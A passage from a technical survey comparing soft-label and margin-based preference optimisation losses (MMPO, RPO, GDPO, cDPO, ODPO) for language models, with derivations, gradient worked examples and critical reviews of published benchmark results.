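The scaling factor γ equals 1/α, where α is the score temperature. Training stops when σ(h) = p̂, which happens when the implicit reward gap h equals the scaled score gap, (r_w − r_l)/α. This is why the method is called margin matching.

With two responses, InfoNCA is the same loss as MMPO. Its weight for the better response is exp(r_w/α) / (exp(r_w/α) + exp(r_l/α)). Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_w/α) gives σ((r_w − r_l)/α), which is MMPO's soft label p̂. The same step turns the model's probability q_w into σ(s_w − s_l), which is ρ. InfoNCA's cross-entropy, −w_w · log q_w − w_l · log q_l, then becomes the cDPO loss, −p̂ · log ρ − (1 − p̂) · log(1 − ρ).

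The formulas match, but the published experiments used very different temperatures. Chen and colleagues set α to 0.01 by default, which makes almost every soft label equal to 1. For 7B models on UltraFeedback, Kim and colleagues used γ = 1.1, or α = 0.91, so a pair with a score gap of 1 gets a soft label of 0.75. Kim and colleagues' experiments are therefore a much better test of whether using the size of the score gap helps.

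Matching also restores the effect of the KL penalty in the objective from which DPO is derived. At the stopping point, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to π_ref · exp(r/(αβ)), at least over the responses in the data, which is the solution of the KL-penalised objective with a penalty of αβ. DPO with one hard label per pair has no stopping point, so the penalty doesn't limit how far the model should move from π_ref.

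### RPO: a distance between two gaps

Developers at NVIDIA introduced Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) to train a 340-billion-parameter chat model. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) explains that some rejected responses in their data were only slightly worse than the preferred ones. DPO widens the gap regardless, which they say leads to overfitting and makes the model "unlearn" good responses. RPO instead penalises the distance between the implicit reward gap and the score gap:

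L = D[h ‖ η · (r_w − r_l)]

The factor η plays the part of 1/α. NVIDIA chose as its distance the KL divergence between two coin tosses, one with probability p̂ = σ(η · (r_w − r_l)) and one with probability ρ:

D = p̂ · log(p̂/ρ) + (1 − p̂) · log((1 − p̂)/(1 − ρ))

Expanding the logarithms gives the cDPO loss plus p̂ · log p̂ + (1 − p̂) · log(1 − p̂). The added terms depend only on the scores, so they don't affect training, and RPO with this distance has the same gradient as MMPO.

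*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns RPO into a general framework. DPO is the case where the score gap is infinite, and cDPO is the case where every pair has the same finite gap. The extension to several responses compares the softmax of the implicit rewards with the softmax of the scaled scores, so it is the same method as InfoNCA.

The framework also allows a squared distance, ½(h − t)², where t is the scaled score gap. *Robust Preference Optimization* uses this distance under the name reward model distillation. The squared distance is also smallest at h = t, but it gives each pair a weight of t − h, which has no upper limit. Suppose t is 6.6 and the model has reached h = 4. The KL version gives the pair a weight of less than 0.02, because the corresponding probabilities, 0.999 and 0.982, are nearly the same, while the squared version gives it a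 weight of 2.6. Squared distance makes the model reproduce large gaps accurately, but it also gives the most influence to pairs whose gaps are large by mistake.

### The near tie and the clear pair

With the shared example's score temperature of 3, the soft labels are 0.58 for the near tie and 0.88 for the clear pair, and training stops at h = 0.33 and h = 2 respectively. At the first step, where ρ = 0.5 for both pairs, their sample weights are 0.08 and 0.38, compared with 0.5 for both under DPO. The squared version applies forces of 0.33 and 2, so it favours the clear pair slightly more.

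The two losses differ more later in training. When the clear pair reaches h = 2 and the near tie h = 0.2, DPO gives them weights of 0.12 and 0.45. Soft labels give them weights of 0 and 0.03, so the clear pair no longer contributes to training. If the near tie then reached h = 1, its soft-label weight would be −0.15 and training would pull A and B back together, while DPO would still push them apart with a weight of 0.27.

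These numbers depend heavily on the score temperature:

| α | Soft label, A–B | Stops at h | First weight | Soft label, A–D | Stops at h | First weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 600 | 0.50 |
| 0.91 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.999 | 6.6 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

At the temperature that Kim and colleagues used for their 7B models, MMPO treats the clear pair almost exactly as DPO does and differs only on the near tie. At α = 10, it barely trains on either pair. A high temperature therefore works partly like a lower learning rate, so a fair comparison with DPO has to tune both temperature and learning rate.

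### MMPO's results

Kim and colleagues started from the 2B and 7B Gemma models and Llama 3 8B, all after supervised fine-tuning on dialogues. They trained on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs and, separately, on 55,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains answers to Reddit posts, scored by upvotes minus downvotes. The table shows MT-bench scores.

| Model | Data | Before preference training | DPO | MMPO |
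|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | – | 7.41 | 7.58 |
| Gemma 2B | SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B | SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The gains on UltraFeedback are small, and MT-bench may not be able to measure them. Kim and colleagues reported whichever checkpoint scored highest on MT-bench, so they used the same test to select the models and to evaluate them. Their MT-bench scores also appear unstable. Removing the 6% of UltraFeedback pairs with equal scores cut DPO's MT-bench score from 7.40 to 6.93, a bigger change than any of MMPO's gains on that dataset, yet keeping only the 35% of pairs with the largest gaps gave 7.07. Sun and colleagues also found that MT-bench scores fluctuated too much during training to distinguish two datasets, although a more direct measure could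 distinguish them.

On SHP the gains are larger, and DPO made the 7B model worse than it was before preference training. Vote counts are noisy, and Kim and colleagues deliberately sampled pairs across the full range of score gaps, including many decided by one or two votes. Most of the gain doesn't require soft labels. DPO trained only on the 57% of pairs with gaps above five votes scored 7.08, recovering 0.59 points of MMPO's 0.74-point advantage.

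Using the same soft label for every pair didn't help. On UltraFeedback, cDPO with p̂ = 0.9 or 0.8 gave the 7B model a score of 7.12, below plain DPO. If MMPO's gain on this dataset is real, it comes from giving different pairs different targets.

RewardBench does not use GPT-4 as a judge, but measures how often a model's own implicit reward is higher for the better response. MMPO raised this accuracy from 59.4% to 62.3% for Gemma 2B, from 73.0% to 75.6% for Gemma 7B and from 71.8% to 72.7% for Llama 3. The 7B model improved most on reasoning and on older human preference datasets, but its accuracy on safety prompts fell from 73.7% to 71.1%. On the older datasets, the 7B model's calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.198 to 0.097.

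For example, two answers in SHP to a question about the film *Terminator* scored 142 and 140. The DPO model gave the first a preference probability of 0.96, while the MMPO model was less confident and gave it 0.69. With the setting Kim and colleagues used for their 7B models on SHP, the soft label for a gap of two votes is 0.65.

Kim and colleagues also followed the 7B models through three epochs of training on UltraFeedback. In the third epoch, DPO's average implicit reward gap on held-out pairs rose sharply and its MT-bench score fell. MMPO's gap stayed moderate and its score improved, as expected with a finite target. But MMPO's score had dipped in the first epoch, which they attribute to underfitting, so the advantage may not carry over to runs that stop after one epoch.

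### RPO against DPO

NVIDIA trained its 340B production model with DPO on 160,000 examples, then ran three rounds of RPO on a different set of 300,000, with η = 1. Accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.7% after DPO to 79.9% after the last round of RPO, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 88.5% to 92.3%. NVIDIA didn't run further rounds of DPO on the new data for comparison, so the extra examples and training may account for the improvement.

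Sun and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, later ran a controlled comparison in which they treated the scores of one reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, as the true measure of quality. Starting from fine-tuned Llama 3 models, they sampled several responses to each of 120,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, scored them with the reward model, and paired the best response with a random one. They used the same reward model to compare the trained models with their starting points, on held-out prompts of the same kind and on AlpacaEval prompts.

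| Loss and responses per prompt | 8B, chatbot prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, chatbot prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 2 | 70.5 | 71.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| RPO with KL distance, 2 | 69.1 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| RPO with KL distance, 4 | 70.2 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| RPO with squared distance, 2 | 63.3 | 62.8 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| RPO with squared distance, 4 | 60.1 | 63.8 | 76.1 | 73.4 |

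All figures are win rates in per cent, averaged over three runs at 8B and taken from single runs at 70B. DPO and RPO with the KL distance are within each other's error margins at 8B, and DPO is slightly ahead at 70B. RPO with the squared distance does clearly worse at both sizes, perhaps because pairs with large gaps dominate its updates.

The test favoured RPO because the scores came from the same judge that evaluated the results. The scores therefore contained no errors, yet using the sizes of the gaps brought no gain. The hard labels were also free of errors, though, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from soft labels when some labels are wrong. It is also unclear how much RPO differed from DPO in this test. Sun and colleagues searched values of η from 1 to 100, and at η = 100 a gap of just 0.05 produces a soft label of 0.99. If they chose a value near 100, RPO was nearly the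 same as DPO.

Using four responses instead of two also made little difference, unlike in the UltraFeedback experiments of Chen and colleagues. The extra responses may have added less variety here because they all came from the model being trained, whereas UltraFeedback's responses come from several models.

Sun and colleagues recommend RPO with the KL distance even for fixed datasets, but these results don't support that recommendation. In a single round of training, RPO did best online, where the 70B model reached 85.7% on chatbot prompts. Three rounds raised the figure to about 90%, whether the model generated its responses during training or before each round. They didn't test DPO online, so they can't separate the effect of fresh responses from the effect of the scores.

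A newer study uses UltraFeedback and a judge from another model family. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. RPO was the best method in one of the six comparisons, Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval, and the paper's own losses led in the other five. Those losses had an advantage, since Viano and colleagues tried five settings for two of them but used standard DPO settings for most other methods. When they retuned the other methods for much smaller models, RPO was among the best at 135 and 360 million parameters.

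Viano and colleagues call RPO hard to tune and blame a non-smooth loss. NVIDIA's version is smooth, and its gradient with respect to h never exceeds 1 in size. But Viano and colleagues write the KL divergence with its two distributions swapped, which changes the negative gradient to ρ(1 − ρ) · (t − h). This gradient shrinks when the model is confidently wrong, which is when correction matters most. If they trained with this form, their results are weaker evidence about the loss that NVIDIA used.

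One of their own losses, ML-RDPO, adds the squared distance to the ordinary DPO loss. They argue on theoretical grounds that it needs less data than DPO. Hard labels reveal little about large differences in reward, because a response that wins 99% of comparisons and one that wins 99.9% look alike in a small sample. The known guarantees for DPO therefore require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, whereas with accurate scores the growth is polynomial. ML-RDPO can also skip the squared term for pairs without scores, and in a test with Mistral-7B it beat DPO even when half of the pairs had no scores.

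### Calibrated scores and the choice of α

Soft labels are calibrated if, in pairs labelled 0.75, the favoured response wins about three times in four. Calibration requires score gaps of the right size as well as the correct ranking. MMPO and RPO behave like DPO if the gaps are too large, and training stops before the model has learned preferences that the data support if they are too small.

Changing α corrects only the overall scale. It doesn't help if a step from 8 to 9 means more than a step from 3 to 4, or if a judge's scores vary more for essays than for code. For example, when the scores are vote counts, answers with 142 and 140 votes get the same soft label as answers with 3 and 1, although one answer in the second pair has three times as many votes as the other.

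The scores must also be accurate. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that distillation needs a reliable reward model, which developers may have to extract from noisy preferences. It proposes training against a family of plausible reward models and maximising the improvement under the least favourable one. Sun and colleagues measured how much an unreliable reward model can harm online training. When they replaced the true judge with a reward model fitted to its preferences, the 8B model's win rate on chatbot prompts fell from 78.6% to 57.3%. The fitted model's scores kept rising during training while the true judge's scores fell.

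Where scores are missing, Kim and colleagues suggest estimating the gap from how similar the two texts are. Similarity falls as GPT-4's score gap grows, but it varies so much that it would be a poor guide for individual pairs.

The best value of γ seems to depend on the model as well as the scores. Kim and colleagues halved γ from 2.2 to 1.1 on UltraFeedback when they moved from the 2B to the 7B model, and doubled it from 0.15 to 0.3 on SHP. If γ only calibrated the scores, one value per dataset would suit every model. The setting can also determine whether training helps. When Viano and colleagues varied the weight of the squared term in ML-RDPO, the AlpacaEval win rate of one 7B model ranged from 2.4% to 23.5%, compared with 15.1% before preference training. In a related loss that uses the score gap as a margin, the best setting for a 1.7B model gave the scores twenty times as much weight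 as the best setting for a 7B model. They say their theory doesn't explain this difference.

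## Geometric averaging: smaller updates on near ties

Furuta and colleagues proposed geometric-averaged DPO (GDPO) in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*. GDPO uses the soft label p̂ to make uncertain pairs count for less. MMPO and RPO use the same label to set the point at which training on a pair stops, but GDPO has no stopping point. Furuta and colleagues also report that cDPO with a separate soft label for each pair, which is the same loss as MMPO, does worse than plain DPO, sometimes by a wide margin, whereas Kim and colleagues found that it does better.

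### From averaged likelihoods to a factor inside the sigmoid

In the DPO loss, GDPO replaces the probability of the preferred response with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities:

π(y_w|x)^p̂ · π(y_l|x)^(1 − p̂)

The rejected response gets the same expression with the exponents swapped, and the replacement applies to both the trained model and the reference policy. The likelihoods are unchanged when p̂ = 1, while at p̂ = 0.5 the two averages are identical and the pair contributes nothing to the update.

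Logarithms turn exponents into multipliers, so the replacement mixes the implicit rewards s_w and s_l. The preferred side becomes p̂ · s_w + (1 − p̂) · s_l, and the rejected side becomes (1 − p̂) · s_w + p̂ · s_l. Subtracting the second from the first leaves (2p̂ − 1) · (s_w − s_l), which is (2p̂ − 1) · h. The loss is therefore

L = −log σ((2p̂ − 1) · h)

A geometric average of probabilities doesn't add up to one over all responses. Furuta and colleagues treat the missing normalising constants as fixed and drop them, so the derivation motivates the loss but doesn't prove that it fits a probability model. The loss is easier to understand as DPO with β multiplied by 2p̂ − 1 for each pair.

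For the gradient, write ρ′ = σ((2p̂ − 1) · h). The derivative of the loss with respect to h is −(2p̂ − 1) · (1 − ρ′), and the gradient of h is the same as in DPO, so

∇L = −β · (2p̂ − 1) · (1 − ρ′) · [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)]

The sample weight is (2p̂ − 1)(1 − ρ′), and the label affects it in two opposing ways. On a near tie, the factor 2p̂ − 1 makes the update smaller, but the label also enters ρ′, where it makes the update fade more slowly.

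### The same first step as cDPO

At the first step ρ and ρ′ are both 0.5. GDPO's weight is then (2p̂ − 1)/2, or p̂ − 0.5, which is also cDPO's weight. With equal β, the two losses take the same first step on any dataset. In the shared example, that means 0.08 for the near tie (A–B) and 0.38 for the clear pair (A–D). The weights separate as h grows:

| h | DPO, either pair | cDPO, near tie | GDPO, near tie | cDPO, clear pair | GDPO, clear pair |
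|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.15 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.30 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.40 | 0.06 | −0.10 | 0.03 |

cDPO's weight turns negative once a pair passes its stopping point, while GDPO's shrinks but never reaches zero. On the near tie it hardly shrinks at all, and past about h = 2.7 it is larger than DPO's. So GDPO slows down training on near ties but doesn't prevent the model from eventually learning them too strongly. When the clear pair is at h = 2 and the near tie at 0.2, GDPO's weights are 0.14 and 0.08, whereas DPO's favour the near tie.

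At p̂ = 0.5, cDPO holds the odds between the two responses at the reference policy's value. GDPO gives such a pair no weight, so updates from other pairs can move those odds freely. Furuta and colleagues object that cDPO makes unnecessary updates on pairs with p̂ near 0.5 because it forces the two likelihoods to be balanced, but at p̂ = 0.5 it makes them equal only if they are equal under the reference policy. Which method handles these pairs better depends on whether letting the odds drift does any harm.

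They also prove that GDPO can come closer to the best possible policy than DPO. The proof assumes that DPO overestimates reward gaps and that GDPO's gaps equal DPO's multiplied by 2p̂ − 1. The loss doesn't guarantee the second assumption, because GDPO needs a larger h than DPO to reach the same loss on a pair. Its gaps are therefore smaller only while training is incomplete. In their experiments, GDPO's gaps grew more slowly than DPO's.

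### Why GDPO needs a larger β

An update is proportional to β times the sample weight. At β = 0.1, this product starts at 0.05 for every pair under DPO, while under GDPO it starts at 0.008 for the near tie and 0.038 for the clear pair. GDPO therefore trains more slowly on every pair with a label below 1. Raising GDPO's β to 0.3 increases its starting values to 0.025 and 0.114. Pairs with p̂ above two thirds then get a larger first update than under DPO at β = 0.1, and pairs with p̂ below two thirds get a smaller one. Furuta and colleagues describe this as an implicit filter on the labels.

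The paper tests values of β from 0.1 to 0.5 on one dataset. GDPO did best at 0.3 and DPO at 0.1. Since 0.1 was the lowest value tested, DPO might have done even better with a smaller β. cDPO used DPO's β throughout, and the paper reports no search for a better one.

### How Furuta and colleagues tested it

The 2024 experiments trained PaLM 2-XS, a small model in Google's PaLM 2 family, using soft labels from the much larger PaLM 2-L. PaLM 2-L received a prompt with two responses marked (1) and (2). The soft label p̂ was the softmax of its log-probabilities for those two markers, averaged over both orders of presentation. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists this technique beside two others, averaging repeated verdicts and asking the judge for a number. DPO used hard labels derived from the same p̂, so all the losses used labels from the same judge.

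The researchers found few moderate labels in the standard datasets. In Reddit TL;DR (summaries) and Anthropic Helpful (conversations), most values of p̂ were either near 0.5 or above 0.95, so they built new pairs by pairing the winning response from each original pair with a response from PaLM 2-L. They did the same for Anthropic Harmless, whose prompts often ask for something dangerous, and for Plasma Plan, which contains step-by-step plans for everyday goals. Two further versions of Plasma Plan contain even fewer confident labels. "Skewed" excludes every pair with p̂ of 0.8 or more, and in "Stairs" the number of pairs falls steadily as confidence rises.

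PaLM 2-L then compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4's. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Dataset | Before preference training | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 3.80 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 4.70 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 5.74 | 16.23 | 16.11 | 19.83 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 31.54 | 41.02 | 39.53 | 43.31 |
| Plasma Plan | 24.51 | 66.20 | 35.66 | 72.36 |
| Plasma Plan Skewed | 24.51 | 67.60 | 44.60 | 72.36 |
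| Plasma Plan Stairs | 24.51 | 65.85 | 46.23 | 68.87 |

GDPO leads in every comparison, though on TL;DR it beats DPO by seven prompts out of 1,000. Furuta and colleagues report that GDPO's improvements are statistically significant, but they trained each model only once, so the significance test can't account for variation between training runs.

cDPO is far behind DPO only on the Plasma Plan sets. On Helpful the two differ by two prompts out of 1,639. The 30-point deficit on Plasma Plan also depends on how one measures it. Against PaLM 2-L's plans, cDPO won 75.96% of comparisons and DPO 83.16%. If one averages the judge's probabilities instead of counting every value of at least 0.5 as a win, the deficit against GPT-4 shrinks to about nine points. Many of the verdicts were apparently close.

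The ranking holds for other base models. On Plasma Plan, Gemma-2B's win rates against PaLM 2-L's plans were 57.14% with DPO, 50.52% with cDPO and 60.86% with GDPO. Gemma-7B's were 79.56%, 74.33% and 82.58%. The order was the same for both models on Skewed and Stairs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, at least for this task and this judge.

On the original response pairs, relabelled by PaLM 2-L, the differences between the methods nearly disappear. DPO, cDPO and GDPO had win rates against GPT-4 of 6.70%, 5.40% and 6.40% on TL;DR, 17.94%, 16.17% and 18.61% on Helpful, and 32.65%, 33.21% and 33.46% on Harmless. Because most of the labels are near 0.5 or 1, GDPO amounts to DPO with the near ties removed, and removing them made little difference here.

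Furuta and colleagues conclude that moderate labels lead to better models than confident ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the rebuilt pairs also contain different texts. On Harmless, DPO gained more than eight points from the rebuilt data, even though it never uses the size of p̂.

The judge is a larger concern, because PaLM 2-L labelled the training data, judged the results and chose among the final checkpoints. It agreed with people on 81.3% of plan comparisons, but its instructions specified complete and informative plans, which may favour long ones. In the published samples, the plan for gathering dirty laundry has three steps after cDPO, six after DPO and seven after GDPO. The plan for an online survey task has six, eight and eleven. Two samples are weak evidence, but a bias towards longer plans would produce the same ranking of methods, and the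 win rates don't correct for length.

### Variants for other losses

The same replacement works in other losses. IPO's squared loss, with h as defined for DPO, has a target of 0.5 for h on every pair. Its conservative form, cIPO, lowers the target to p̂ − 0.5. The geometric version, GIPO, keeps the target at 0.5 and multiplies the loss by (2p̂ − 1)². In the shared example, GIPO's first update is about 21 times as strong for the clear pair as for the near tie, compared with under five times for GDPO.

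The replacement gives the published GIPO formula only if IPO's target also shrinks by a factor of 2p̂ − 1, as it does in cIPO. If the target stays unchanged, putting (2p̂ − 1) · h into IPO's loss moves the minimum to h = 0.5/(2p̂ − 1), which is 3.0 for the near tie and 0.66 for the clear pair. That loss would push near ties furthest apart.

GROPO applies the factor to ROPO, which combines the DPO loss with a bounded term to limit the influence of wrong labels. Both geometric variants usually beat their parent losses. On Helpful against GPT-4, ROPO won 17.45% and GROPO 20.13%. On Harmless against PaLM 2-L, IPO won 80.36%, cIPO 81.85% and GIPO 87.24%. On Plasma Plan against GPT-4, all three squared losses stayed near 31%, so the choice of parent loss mattered far more than the geometric factor. The results table seems to contain copying errors, because IPO and ROPO have the same pair of figures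 to two decimals for Harmless against GPT-4, as do cIPO and GROPO.

Furuta and colleagues found ROPO, the parent loss, about level with DPO, but a newer comparison in *PLC-DPO* (2026) mostly favors ROPO. Qwen2.5-7B trained with ROPO on UltraFeedback won 58.7% to 59.9% of comparisons with its DPO counterpart on three sets of prompts and 48.3% on a fourth. The comparison doesn't include GROPO, so it doesn't show whether the geometric factor would improve on ROPO.

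Furuta and colleagues also tried online training on Plasma Plan, where the model generates new pairs as it learns. The soft labels came either from a small reward model or from the model's own ρ. GDPO did best with both sources. With labels from ρ, DPO got worse, presumably because it treated every weak preference as certain.

### A better classifier that writes worse text

To explain cDPO's poor plans, Furuta and colleagues measured how often each model's implicit reward favours the response that PaLM 2-L prefers. Every method did well on pairs like those in training. DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 61.6% on pairs containing GPT-4 plans and to 66.3% on pairs containing GPT-3.5 plans, while GDPO's fell less. cDPO had the highest average accuracy, even though it wrote the worst plans of the three.

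The paper's explanation starts from a simulation with 100 possible actions, whose reward rises steadily from the first to the last. The training data has two peaks, one at a low-reward action and the other at a high-reward one. The simulation fitted a reward function r with each loss and computed the resulting policy as the data distribution times exp(r), normalised. cDPO recovered the preferences accurately, but its most likely action stayed at the low-reward peak. DPO and GDPO moved probability to better actions. A language model trained with cDPO would then produce low-reward outputs under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token.

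The simulation is weaker evidence against soft targets than it appears. If the fitted reward is correct, cDPO's policy exactly solves the KL-penalised objective with β = 1. The low-reward peak remains because the penalty is strong relative to the rewards. A smaller β or sharper labels would move the peak. DPO moves it by treating every preference as certain, which inflates the reward gaps.

The language experiments mostly used β = 0.1, which makes a large difference. Suppose the reference policy gives a poor answer a probability of 60% and a better answer 40%, and the soft label for the better one is 0.58. With β = 1, cDPO stops once the odds have shifted by a factor of 1.4, and the poor answer is still more likely. With β = 0.1, the factor is 28, and the better answer becomes 19 times as likely as the poor one. The reference policy's probabilities for two long responses can differ by far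 more than 60 to 40, so greedy decoding may still cause some harm. But greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which may not produce the most likely response, so the analogy with a single action is loose.

Comparing greedy with sampled answers from the same models would test the explanation directly. Furuta and colleagues generated all their answers greedily, so their results can't separate the effect of decoding from that of the loss.

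Fitting preferences can also make a model worse when responses are sampled rather than decoded greedily. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with one adjustable parameter. In this policy, raising the first response's probability always lowers the second's relative to the third. When 50 of 60 comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO fits that majority and makes the second response, which is the best, the least likely. The average reward of sampled responses then falls below its starting value. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO raises the average reward. This mismatch between fitting preferences and increasing reward comes from an inflexible model and unbalanced data, and it affects DPO too.

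Better classification does not have to make the generated text worse. Kim and colleagues trained separate reward models with MMPO's soft targets, which raised accuracy on RewardBench from 63.6% to 65.7% for the 2B model and from 73.3% to 74.6% for the 7B model. They then used each reward model to pick the best of n answers written by a fine-tuned model. With soft targets, the MT-bench score of the chosen answers kept rising up to n = 256, while with hard labels it peaked at n = 64. Their MMPO language models also beat DPO on both classification and writing.

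### Why soft targets lose in one paper and win in another

The three direct comparisons differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | Source of soft labels | Tuning of the soft-target loss | Judge | Result against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furuta and colleagues | PaLM 2-L probabilities | DPO's β, no search reported | PaLM 2-L | Much worse on plans, about level elsewhere |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4 scores, Reddit votes | γ chosen by validation accuracy | GPT-4 | Slightly better on GPT-4 scores, clearly better on votes |
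| Sun and colleagues | Reward model scores | Searched | Same reward model | About level at 8B, slightly worse at 70B |

All three rows use related models for labelling and judging, so that can't explain the conflict. A judge's bias toward long plans could explain some of cDPO's deficit on Plasma Plan.

Label distribution is a plausible cause. With the γ that Kim and colleagues used for 7B models, 58% of UltraFeedback pairs have soft labels above 0.75 and 35% have labels above 0.90, so MMPO behaves much like DPO on about a third of the data. The rebuilt datasets have more labels between 0.7 and 0.9, and Plasma Plan Skewed has none at or above 0.8. But if moderate labels were the only problem, cDPO should do worse on Skewed than on the full Plasma Plan set. It fell from 75.96% to 68.64% against PaLM 2-L but rose from 35.66% to 44.60% against GPT-4. Swings this large in opposite directions suggest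 that something besides the labels varied between these single runs.

Tuning fits the pattern better, because cDPO loses heavily only in the study that reports no search over its settings. At β = 0.1, cDPO's initial gradient is a third as strong as GDPO's at β = 0.3, and it fades to zero at the target. Raising cDPO's β to 0.3 might not help, because the clear pair would then reach its target after a log-odds shift of 6.7 instead of 20. Sharper labels would move the target further away, and Kim and colleagues tuned label sharpness. They attribute MMPO's weak first epoch to underfitting, which could also have held cDPO back on Plasma Plan, although no experiment has separated this effect from that of greedy decoding.

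Even in the paper by Furuta and colleagues, soft targets sometimes do better than DPO. When they trained on Helpful and Harmless together, cDPO scored 72.73% against PaLM 2-L on helpfulness and 72.37% on harmlessness, compared with 71.57% and 70.26% for DPO. GDPO again scored higher than both. So the evidence doesn't support a general rule that soft targets make text worse. The evidence for GDPO over DPO is stronger, since the advantage held across datasets and three base models, but it all comes from one group's runs with one judge.

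Later tests of related losses also gave mixed results. *ADPO* (2025) compares hard and soft labels in 12 synthetic scenarios. Hard labels did better in seven, including two of the three with heavy noise, and soft labels did better in five, including two of the three in which the test data differed from the training data. RPO's results were mixed in the 2026 comparison by Viano and colleagues.

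## ODPO: the score gap as a required margin

GDPO multiplies the implicit reward gap h by a factor computed from the label. DPO with an offset (ODPO) subtracts a margin from h instead. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, define the loss as

L = −log σ(h − m), with m = c · f(g)

Here g is the score gap, f is an increasing function and c scales the margin m. If f leaves the gap unchanged, c is 1/α, where α is the score temperature. With c = 0, ODPO is the same as DPO. A positive margin shifts the DPO loss curve to the right by m, so a pair with a clear winner needs a larger implicit reward difference than a close pair to reach the same loss.

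The idea comes from reward models. In 2023, Meta used graded margins for the reward model of Llama 2. Meta's annotators chose between four strengths of preference, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure", and Viano and colleagues describe a loss with three possible margins. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) explains that such a margin trains a reward model to separate two responses by a sufficient amount as well as to rank them. Widening the gap in a reward model changes only the scores, but in ODPO it changes the language model itself, because h consists of that model's own log-probabilities.

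Other methods use a margin without grades. SimPO, for example, uses one fixed margin for every pair and has no reference policy. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) expresses ODPO and SimPO with the same formula.

### The derivation from noisy rewards

Suppose that someone compares two responses by their implicit rewards, but random noise disturbs each reward. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the difference between the two noisy rewards follows a logistic distribution with its centre at h. The probability that the difference is below some value t is then σ(t − h). The preferred response therefore wins with probability 1 − σ(−h) = σ(h), which is the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that it wins by more than m is

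1 − σ(m − h) = σ(h − m)

Maximising the logarithm of this probability gives the ODPO loss.

Khorasani and colleagues point out that the probability of exceeding a margin differs from the probability of the label. For a pair with h = 0 and m = 2, each response has a 12% chance of winning by more than 2, and the loss doesn't model the remaining 76%, where the difference is smaller. A full model of graded labels would also need an upper boundary for each grade, because "slightly better" means the difference was small as well as positive. ODPO has only the lower boundary, so unlike MMPO and RPO it has no stopping point.

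### Why a margin is also a sample weight

The derivative of −log σ(h − m) with respect to h is −(1 − σ(h − m)), which equals −σ(m − h). The full gradient is

∇L = −β · σ(m − h) · [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)]

The direction of the update is the same as in DPO, and only the sample weight changes, from σ(−h) to σ(m − h). Dividing the new weight by the old one gives

σ(m − h) / σ(−h) = e^m · (1 + e^h) / (e^m + e^h)

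So a margin affects the gradient like a multiplier on the DPO loss that changes during training. The multiplier starts at 2σ(m) when h = 0 and approaches e^m as h grows.

In the shared example, setting the margin to a third of the score gap gives m = 1/3 for the near tie (A–B) and m = 2 for the clear pair (A–D).

| h | DPO, either pair | ODPO, near tie | ODPO, clear pair | Ratio of ODPO weights |
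|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 4.8 |

ODPO's starting weights are σ(1/3) and σ(2), which are the soft labels p̂ of the two pairs. These weights favour the clear pair by only 1.5 to 1, whereas GDPO's factor of 2p̂ − 1 favours it by 4.6 to 1. When the margin is zero or more, ODPO never gives a pair less weight than DPO does, so near ties still contribute to training, though less than clear pairs.

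ODPO favors clear pairs more strongly later in training. At equal h, the ratio of the clear pair's weight to the near tie's approaches e^(5/3), or about 5.3. When the clear pair has reached h = 2 and the near tie only 0.2, ODPO weights them 0.50 and 0.53, while DPO weights them 0.12 and 0.45. The margin therefore roughly cancels DPO's tendency to concentrate on the near tie.

A weight on the loss can also be interpreted as a margin. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight based on a reward model's estimate of the gap, and describes the result as an effective target margin. The weights amplify hard pairs and dampen easy ones. If the hard pairs are those with small estimated gaps, this is the opposite of ODPO, which emphasizes pairs with large gaps.

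### Margin size and β

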